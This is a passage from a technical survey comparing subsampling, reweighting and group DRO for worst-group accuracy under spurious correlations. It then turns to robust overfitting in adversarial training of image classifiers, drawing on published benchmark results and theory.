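The memorization account explains the benefit of subsampling in terms of the number of points that each feature leaves unfitted. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues give a geometric explanation that doesn't require noise features. A max-margin classifier depends on the outermost points of each class, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme points. Chaudhuri and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in random samples, to work out when this matters.

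Suppose that two classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −4 and 4, and that the training set has 10,000 points from the first and 100 from the second. The point closest to the other class is on average 3.85 from its own center in the large class and 2.51 in the small one, so these points are at about −0.15 and 1.49. The threshold midway between them is 0.67, which is too close to the minority. The minority's error is then about 0.043%, 14 times its error with a threshold at 0. If both classes have 100 points, their extremes are equally far from the centers on average, so the threshold varies around 0.

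Uniform distributions have no tails, so even a sample of 100 reaches almost to the edge. If the classes are uniform on intervals of length 1 that meet at 0, the same sample sizes put the threshold at about 0.005. The minority error is then about 0.5%, and subsampling gives about the same worst-class error on average. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that in this case, subsampling has at least about a 1/16 chance of doing worse than keeping all the data.

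When groups rather than classes are unbalanced, the tails affect the direction of the classifier. Let each group be a round cloud of points, with the spurious attribute moving the center by a distance $\|\psi\|$ one way or the other. The majority and minority clouds of the same class then have centers $2\|\psi\|$ apart. If $R_{\text{maj}}$ and $R_{\text{min}}$ are the distances that the two samples reach from their centers, the theorem requires roughly

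$$R_{\text{maj}}-R_{\text{min}}\ \ge\ 2\|\psi\| .$$

Under this condition, the majority cloud surrounds the minority cloud, so no minority points are support vectors. The max-margin classifier approaches the one trained without any minority points, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error. For uniform clouds, the difference in how far the two clouds extend vanishes as the sample sizes grow, and the classifier eventually uses only the core feature even without subsampling.

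This condition is easier to meet when the spurious feature is weak, which is hard to reconcile with the image datasets. With normal distributions and the group sizes of Waterbirds, the difference in reach is only about 0.9 standard deviations, so the condition holds only if the background shifts the features by less than half a standard deviation each way. A network that can easily tell water from land probably separates them by more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so tails could still contribute when the groups' feature distributions only partly overlap.

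Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the effect on real data by reducing the features of a fine-tuned ResNet50 to the four directions that contained about 99% of their variance. Balancing the groups by subsampling, instead of using all the data, raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier on these four features from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The results with all 2,048 features were almost the same. Subsampling can therefore help even when the last layer doesn't have thousands of spare dimensions for memorizing points. The features also had longer tails than a uniform distribution, as the theory requires. But the researchers did not test reweighting on the four features, and it might have worked equally well if a linear classifier could not separate the data.

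### How much the majority's data can help

A better algorithm might use the discarded examples to beat subsampling. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022), Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto prove a limit on what any algorithm can gain. They consider inputs between 0 and 1 and two classes whose densities change gradually. Excess error is the error on balanced test data beyond that of the best possible classifier. For every algorithm, there is a pair of classes for which the expected excess error is at least

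$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Even with unlimited majority data, a classifier still has to decide at each input which class is more likely, and it knows the minority's density only from a few examples.

A simple form of subsampling achieves this rate. It balances the classes, divides the inputs into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ intervals and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess error is at most a constant times $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples. The theorem describes the rate, not the actual size of the error. For 56 minority examples, the lower bound is only 0.04 percentage points.

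Groups that share a labeling rule but have different inputs are a more hopeful case, because majority examples then help wherever the two groups overlap. Let $\tau$ be the overlap, from 0 for entirely separate groups to 1 for identical ones. The lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\tau\big)^{1/3}} .$$

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the sum in parentheses is 200 for $\tau=0$, about 300 for $\tau=0.01$ and 1,190 for $\tau=0.1$, so an overlap of 10% lowers the bound by about 45%. Chatterji and colleagues think real groups are unlikely to overlap enough for this to matter, but a small overlap is enough when the groups are very uneven in size. Their results do not establish whether an algorithm can reach the lower value.

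They also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images and using reweighted losses with early stopping. Adding more dogs raised balanced test accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. Results with group DRO were similar.

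Despite these results, the discarded data can still be useful in practice. The proof covers every pair of distributions that change gradually, while real classes have more structure that an algorithm can exploit. A network can learn what landbirds look like from images of them on land, and this knowledge also applies on water. Last-layer retraining uses this by learning its features from all the data. Discarding data can also reduce accuracy when there are many classes. In results that Chatterji and colleagues collected for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, subsampling reached 53.1% under a 10:1 imbalance, compared with 59.5% for the best method.

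### When the data cannot be separated

Reweighting keeps its effect in a model that is too small to fit all the data, and it has more examples to learn from than subsampling. *Thumb on the Scale* calculates how much this helps when retraining a last layer with squared loss. It assumes two normally distributed classes of features, with a minority share of $\pi_+$ and a majority share of $\pi_-$. The number of parameters per example, $\delta$, is below 1. The two classes have equal error when the weight on each minority example, relative to a majority example, is

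$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

For a minority share of 0.2 and 0.2 parameters per example, this is

$$4+3\times\frac{0.2}{0.4-0.2}=7 .$$

The usual weight would be 4, the ratio of the class sizes. A rearrangement of the formula makes the correction easier to see. With $n_+$ minority examples, $n_-$ majority examples and $d$ parameters,

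$$\rho=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}.$$

Fitting $d$ parameters in effect uses up $d/2$ examples from each class. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and 200 parameters, 700 and 100 are left, which gives the ratio of 7. Losing 100 examples affects the smaller class more. When there are at least twice as many parameters as minority examples, no finite weight makes the two errors equal.

With a minority share of 0.2, subsampling to equal class sizes leaves 400 of the 1,000 examples, which raises the number of parameters per example from 0.2 to 0.5. The table shows each method's worst-class error in percent for this minority share when each class center is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the centers. We calculated the errors from the paper's equations.

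| Method | 0.2 parameters per example | 0.35 parameters per example |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Weight of 4 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Weight from the formula (7 and 25) | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Subsampling | 9.1 | 26.1 |

Reweighting clearly does better than subsampling here, and its advantage grows as data become scarcer. The exact weight matters much less. The errors for weights of 4 and 7 differ by less than 0.2 points according to the equations in *Thumb on the Scale*, although the paper describes 7 as far better in this setting. With 0.35 parameters per example, the formula's weight of 25 is worse than 4. The proof that the formula minimizes worst-class error assumes that a larger weight on the minority always lowers the minority's error. This assumption fails when so much weight rests on a few examples that the classifier fits their noise.

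The experiments on real images compared different weights, but did not compare reweighting with subsampling. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet34 to recognize straight hair in CelebA, or to tell airplanes from trucks. With only 20 retraining examples, the larger weight from the formula gave a lower worst-class error than a weight equal to the ratio of class sizes. For the number of parameters, the formula used the number of directions that contained 99% of the features' variance, which was three for hair and two for vehicles, rather than the size of the last layer.

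The theory that applies depends on whether we count all the features or only the important directions. Chaudhuri and colleagues also found that four directions held almost all the variance in their 2,048 features. A last layer retrained on 500 Waterbirds images can fit all of them if every feature counts, so subsampling should be better. If only the important directions count, the layer has far fewer parameters than examples, and reweighting should work. Which case holds depends on whether training goes on long enough, and with a weak enough penalty, to use the remaining directions.

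Theories with other goals recommend smaller weights. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average outcome, by an amount $\Delta$. They minimized the average test loss instead of the worst-group error. If the minority makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data, the best share of the total weight to give it is approximately

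$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $d$ the number of input features. For a training share of 0.2, a test share of 0.5, about 0.2 parameters per example and $\Delta=\sigma$, this is one third. Each minority example then has twice the weight of a majority example, not four times. Large weights make the model depend on the noise in a few examples, and this penalty on the average loss outweighs part of the benefit. Since one theory gives 7 and the other 2 for similar proportions, it is safer to tune the weight on validation data. Holstege and colleagues did this for last-layer retraining and found that both average and worst-group accuracy generally improved, most of all when the training set or the minority groups were small.

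*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) also finds a disadvantage to discarding data. Its error bound for subsampling has a larger main term than its bounds for methods that enlarge the minority class, because subsampling leaves fewer examples. The bounds for those methods have an extra term that depends on how well the added examples represent the minority class. All the bounds are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that subsampling does worse.

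### Balancing classes without group labels

A practitioner without group labels can still balance the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* compares three ways of doing this in networks trained until they fit almost all the data: removing examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving it more weight in the loss. The experiments used standard settings and no early stopping.

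On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed under the last two methods as training went on, and ended no higher than it did without balancing. The likely cause is overfitting to the rare group within the smaller class. In CelebA, for example, blond men are a small part of the blond photographs, and balancing the classes trains the network on each of them more often. Accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds, where the larger class is only 3.3 times the size of the smaller one, compared with 5.7 times on CelebA and 7.9 times on CivilComments.

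Removing examples avoided the collapse but failed on Waterbirds. The dataset has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the classes removes about 70% of the landbirds and reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. CelebA doesn't have this problem because its only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Removing dark-haired people keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

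Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling because it averaged 69.6% in their tests, below 73.5% for ERM. The newer results suggest that this advice should depend on where the small groups are. The two studies also differ in tuning. Idrissi and colleagues used group-labeled validation data to choose settings, and sampling the smaller class more often then averaged 76.2%. The collapse in the newer study appeared under standard settings and longer training.

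Combining the methods can avoid both problems. The combined method removes some of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 3:1, and then samples the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. The best ratio was 2:1 on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and 3:1 on CivilComments, with 77.6%. On CelebA, removing examples until the classes were equal was best, at 74.1%. Choosing the ratio by worst-class validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave the same ratios. *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) also found, through exact calculations for linear max-margin classifiers, that mixed strategies improve performance.

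### Conditions that favor each method

Subsampling is better than reweighting when the network will fit all its training data and there is little opportunity to tune a regularization penalty or stopping time. It works best when the network starts with good features and the spurious attribute is a strong shortcut in most of the data, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. The smallest group must also have enough examples to train the chosen part of the network. If only the last layer is trained on the subsample, a few dozen examples per group may be enough, and the earlier layers can still learn features from the full dataset.

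Reweighting is preferable when a small model, a strong penalty or early stopping leaves some training loss in every group. It is especially useful when the smallest group has few examples per parameter, since subsampling would shrink every other group to that group's size. If the smallest group's training loss is close to zero while its validation loss is rising, increasing its weight will probably not help. When the groups differ mainly in how hard they are to fit, as MultiNLI's seem to, group DRO has an advantage over both methods if it also stops before fitting all the training data.

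## Comparisons across benchmarks

Most experiments so far use Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In these datasets, the test data contain the same groups as the training data, and worst-group accuracy shows how well a model would perform if the groups' proportions changed. Larger comparisons have added chest X-rays, wildlife photographs and cartoons, and several found group DRO no better than ERM. However, many of those tests pose a different problem, because the test data come from a source missing from the training data.

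### Unseen domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method on all domains but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. Group DRO treated each training domain as a group. The score was accuracy on the held-out domain, not worst-group accuracy.

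For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy in percent under three rules for choosing the settings. The last two columns leave out the DomainNet dataset.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, six datasets | Group DRO, six datasets |
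|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Validation images from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 74.1 |

Group DRO trailed ERM under every rule, mostly because of DomainNet, where it was about 8 points behind. No other method beat ERM by more than a point on average. The third rule uses data that a practitioner would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as a diagnostic rather than a valid test.

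These results can be explained without interpolation. Group DRO protects against every mixture of the training groups, but cartoons are not a mixture of photographs and paintings. Even a model that performed equally well on all its training domains could fail on a new one.

Zhai and colleagues cite *WILDS* to support their doubts about group DRO in real applications. *WILDS* includes both new domains and known groups in new proportions, but it compared only four methods, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Change is Hard* (2023). On CivilComments, a *WILDS* dataset that tests a change in proportions, Idrissi and colleagues found group DRO 8.6 points ahead of ERM. The doubts are therefore better founded for new domains than for known groups in new proportions.

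### Changed proportions

Yang and colleagues focused on changes in group proportions. They trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguished four problems: a spurious correlation, a rare attribute, a rare class, and an attribute that never appears in the training data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one with three random seeds.

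Their main comparison withheld the attributes, so group DRO had only the classes as groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5%, against 59.9% for ERM. More than half of this gain came from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with about 90% of the images in one class, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. The average gain on the other 11 datasets was 2.0 points, and group DRO did worse than ERM on five of them. Sampling the classes equally gave an average of 64.3%, so the benefit came mainly from balancing the classes.

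Group DRO did better when it had the real groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints three of these results and adds new ones for Colored MNIST, in which a digit's color is the spurious attribute. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

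| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 |

Group DRO beat ERM on all four datasets but was never more than 1.6 points ahead of equal sampling. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group DRO and equal sampling perform about equally well outside MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for the first three datasets by worst-group accuracy on the test data, to find the best each method could do, so a practitioner should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

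Even so, the Waterbirds figure for group DRO is low. It is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got at convergence, and well below the 91.4% they got with a tuned penalty. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and step size of the group weights, but not weight decay, which may explain the shortfall. On CelebA, however, group DRO matched the earlier result without a search over weight decay.

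The type of shift also determined which part of the network benefited from balanced data. With the features fixed, training the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under rare classes. It made no difference for rare attributes, the category that includes MultiNLI, and slightly lowered accuracy when the attribute was missing from training. This is further evidence that MultiNLI poses a different problem from Waterbirds and CelebA.

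### What a tuned result measures

Researchers usually save a network at many points during training and report benchmark results for the version with the best validation score. If worst-group accuracy under group DRO peaks at 85% and falls to 60% once the network has fitted all its training data, the published figure will be close to 85%. A good result for group DRO therefore shows that it works with a well-chosen stopping time, but it may still fail at convergence.

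The stopping rule can matter more than the training method. Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal one that stops at the highest worst-group test accuracy. Across the 12 datasets, stopping at the highest average accuracy fell 10.2 points short of this ideal, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy fell only 2.4 points short. This 7.8-point difference is larger than the 4.6 points between group DRO and ERM in their main comparison.

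Two of the large comparisons included tests without early stopping. Idrissi and colleagues ran theirs with weak regularization, and group DRO's accuracy dropped sharply. Under the third rule of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, every network trained for the same number of steps and only its final state counted, but most of their datasets test unseen domains, so that result is weak evidence about known groups. The benchmarks thus confirm on more datasets that group DRO can beat ERM when it is regularized or stopped early, but direct evidence that it fails at convergence still comes from only a few datasets.

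### Groups of eight images

A more recent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied group DRO to networks that had mostly interpolated already. It used five sources of images:

- Squares, in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the background is spurious
- smiling and unsmiling faces from CelebA, with a watermark whose opacity is spurious
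- the usual hair-color task from CelebA
- Camelyon17, which contains tissue with and without cancer from two hospitals whose images differ in color
- Follicles, in which the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles and their size is spurious.

The first four each had two versions, one with two small groups and one with a single small group. Every version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each small group. Follicles was less extreme, with at least 93 training images per group.

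The study first trained a ResNet18 from random parameters on each of the nine datasets, using ERM for up to 300 epochs. Seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly, all except those trained on Follicles and on the version of the smiling task with two small groups. The study then trained all layers further with group DRO and a strong weight decay of 0.1, and compared the results with last-layer retraining. These are average test accuracies over the nine datasets, in percent.

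| Measure | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four groups | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Worst group | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining on seven datasets, but a higher mean on only five. It was also much slower, often taking several hundred epochs to converge and sometimes more than a thousand, while last-layer retraining usually converged within a few. The datasets were small enough that even the longest runs finished within two hours.

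Weight decay probably explains both the improvement and the slow pace, because it keeps shrinking the parameters until some training loss returns. At the study's learning rate and momentum, weight decay alone would take roughly 7,000 updates to halve the parameters. The comparison includes only test accuracy after correction, so it does not show whether the corrected networks still fitted all their training images.

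Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused training images instead of held-out ones. On most datasets it used 32 images, eight per group, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining. On Follicles it used 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Retraining raised the mean on that dataset by 10.2 points, compared with 6.7 for group DRO. The study therefore does not show that group DRO is better when enough held-out data are available.

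Choosing a network was also unreliable with two validation images per small group, because a network that is right on half of such a group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly. The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, avoids some of these difficulties by adding new examples. It alters images until the network changes its prediction, has a teacher label the results, and trains on those that exposed a mistake. It had the highest mean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that was not available to group DRO.

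### Shifts within groups

Group DRO can also fail when the members of a group differ between training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this by changing only the smallest group. In its version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, and all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy falls from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8% on this version. On Colored MNIST, rotating the test digits of one small group by 90 degrees lowers worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 65.9%.

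In a shifted version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. With correct labels, this shift lowers group DRO's score by about 2.4 points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The shift appears to help when compared with the original data, where group DRO scores 90.6%, because the original mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

This failure does not depend on interpolation. A network could have no generalization gap on blond men without glasses and still fail on blond men with glasses. A stronger penalty or earlier stopping might happen to help, but neither gives group DRO any information about glasses.

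The paper's own method asks for low loss in a region around each training example. Let $z_i$ be the features that the last layer receives for example $i$, and let $\ell(z,y)$ be the loss that results from features $z$. The method minimizes

$$\max_g\ \frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ \max_{\|z-z_i\|\le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ \ell(z,y_i).$$

The inner maximum moves the features in the most harmful direction and can move them further in small groups. With CelebA's original group sizes, the allowed distance for blond men is about seven times that for the largest group. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment, the extra loss depends on the network, so it can still differ between networks that fit every training example. Worst-group accuracy on the shifted CelebA data rose to 72.1%, still far below the accuracy without a shift. On the original data, the method was only 1.1 points better than group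 DRO.

### Label noise and training length

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, give a reason why group DRO might do better than ERM even in a large network. Their argument extends the memorization account to data with wrong labels. Suppose that the core feature always gives the true label, that the spurious feature gives it for a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ training points, and that a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. A model using the core feature has to memorize $\eta n$ points. One using the spurious feature has to memorize

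$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\big],$$

which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. With 1,000 points and $\gamma=0.9$, the counts are 0 and 100 when all labels are right, but 250 and 300 when a quarter are wrong. Noise therefore halves the core feature's advantage. Qiao and Low proved that a linear classifier with enough noise features needs larger parameters to use the core feature if that feature's own extra cost exceeds the saving in memorization.

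This theorem is about ERM. Group DRO has no term that penalizes memorization either, but Qiao and Low expected its focus on the worst group to slow memorization. They tested this on Colored MNIST with two training groups. Color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one group, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. After 5,000 steps on noisy labels, group DRO had memorized fewer wrong labels than ERM and was clearly more accurate on the test data. When they extended training to 20,000 steps with a quarter of the labels wrong, group DRO memorized the wrong labels too.

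The result is compatible with the proofs that the two methods are equivalent, because those proofs describe only the solution that training eventually reaches. The resistance to noise also faded with longer training, which supports the proofs. Two other methods, which penalize differences between the training groups, did not severely memorize the wrong labels even after 20,000 steps.

Group DRO had no clear advantage on real images in Qiao and Low's experiments. With 10% of the labels wrong, its worst-group accuracy was 61.9% on Waterbirds and 63.0% on CelebA, compared with 61.4% and 63.1% for ERM. But this version of ERM added up the average losses of the four groups, which amounts to reweighting, so these results don't compare group DRO with ordinary training. When they instead divided each dataset into two mixed groups, group DRO was 1.0 point ahead on Waterbirds and 3.7 points behind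 on CelebA. They suggest that pretrained networks memorize less of the noise because they need few training steps, which would leave less memorization for group DRO to prevent.

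## Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Like group DRO, adversarial training minimizes a worst-case loss. It protects a classifier against small changes that an attacker makes to its inputs to cause mistakes. The classifier can also do worse on new data if training goes on too long, which researchers call robust overfitting.

### Training on the worst perturbation

An ordinary image classifier often gives the wrong answer after changes to an image that people barely notice. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains on the changed image:

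$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\theta;(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry for each pixel value, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random perturbation and computes, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value in that direction by a small amount, typically 2/255, and trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$. After about ten such steps, the network trains on the result.

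Robust error is the percentage of images that a network misclassifies under attack, and robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error. Stronger attacks give higher robust error, and many studies therefore use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

### Test error that rises during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained networks until they converged. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer, for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% while robust training error kept falling.

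They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives test error in percent at the epoch with the lowest robust error and at the end of training. The limit on perturbations was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
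| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose by 7 to 8 points. Someone who watched only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet result is less precise because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, and its robust error varied widely over the last five epochs.

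The sharp turn in robust error after the learning-rate cut suggested that the cut might cause the overfitting, so they tried other schedules on CIFAR-10. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves but did not prevent overfitting, and their lowest robust error was higher than with a sudden cut. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust error began to rise before any cut. Overfitting therefore seems to depend more on a low learning rate than on a sudden drop in the rate.

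Early stopping avoids most of the harm from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for validation and used them to decide when to stop training a ResNet18. The resulting model had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% at the best epoch.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since the original adversarial training method. TRADES, a later algorithm, penalizes a network when its predictions for an image and a perturbed version of that image differ. Its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% under the same attack when Rice and colleagues picked its best epoch. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose to about 50.6%.

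Other common remedies helped less than early stopping. With the best L2 penalty tested, the ResNet18 ended with a robust error of 55.2%. Cutout, which hides part of each image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 49.1%. Weaker versions of these methods did not prevent the overfitting, and stronger ones kept the network from learning enough. Only training on 500,000 extra images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, lowering the best robust error to 40.2%. This method still needed early stopping because the error fluctuated so much between epochs.

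### What the network overfits

A common explanation for robust overfitting is that the training set is too small. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can require much more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. Overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds severe overfitting at the larger limits but only a mild effect at 2/255.

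*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks the test images that a network classifies robustly at its best epoch but not at the end of training. The network still classifies most of these images correctly when they are unperturbed, but they now lie closer to the decision boundary. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps the useful features but also memorizes noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit. This would explain why accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changes.

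Other accounts focus on particular training examples. In 2022, Yu and colleagues traced the overfitting to examples whose adversarial loss is already small, which do harm when the network fits them further. Another group attributed it to label noise, because a perturbation can change an image enough that its original label is no longer correct. These accounts are compatible, since a network can memorize both noisy pixels and wrong labels.

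### Sharp minima and weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) connects robust overfitting to the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss barely changes. The paper reports how quickly the adversarial loss of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 rose when its parameters were moved in a random direction. The minimum stayed flat until the best epoch, then became sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

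The paper's remedy perturbs the parameters as well as the images. If $\rho(\theta)$ is the average adversarial loss, it minimizes

$$\max_{v}\ \rho(\theta+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l .$$

For each batch, the algorithm first finds the perturbed images, then moves the parameters one step in the direction that raises the batch's loss. It computes the training gradient at these worse parameters, applies the update and undoes the earlier step. The best values of $\gamma$ limit this step to at most about 1% of the size of a layer's weights, and the extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

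Weight perturbation raised the ResNet18's final robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 20.8% to 30.3% on CIFAR-100, where it ended less than half a point below its best epoch. The model still overfit on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell from 59.1% at the best epoch to 55.9% at the end of training. Unlike L2 penalties, cutout and mixup, weight perturbation also improved robust accuracy at the best epoch.

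Random parameter changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. The results do not establish that sharpness causes the overfitting, because memorizing noise could cause both. Flatness also does not determine robust accuracy by itself, since early stopping gave the flattest minimum among the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy.

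### Generated images

If the training set is too small, more images should help. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated more images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. For CIFAR-10, they used a diffusion model already trained without outside images. They then trained a Wide ResNet with different amounts of generated data, keeping the number of updates the same. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

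| Generated images | Best epoch (of 400) | At best epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

With 500,000 or more generated images, the overfitting practically vanished and longer training helped. With 20 million generated images, final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.7%.

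Repetition probably explains much of this. In these runs, 30% of each batch consisted of real images, so the network saw each real image about 120 times instead of 400. It saw each generated image about 140 times when there were 100,000 of them, but less than once on average when there were 50 million. The quality of the generated images also mattered. With 1 million of them, robust accuracy was 63.4% when the diffusion model used 20 steps per image and 57.8% when it used five.

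The diffusion model's images contain no information from outside the original 50,000 photographs, yet a classifier can learn something from these images that it fails to learn from the photographs directly. The problem therefore cannot simply be that the photographs contain too little information.

### Robust accuracy at larger scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took this approach further. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. For perfectly realistic images, they modeled the test loss as

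$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term remains however large the network and the dataset become.

Their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations with current methods. To see where the limit comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.5%. The team judged 727 of these 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else.

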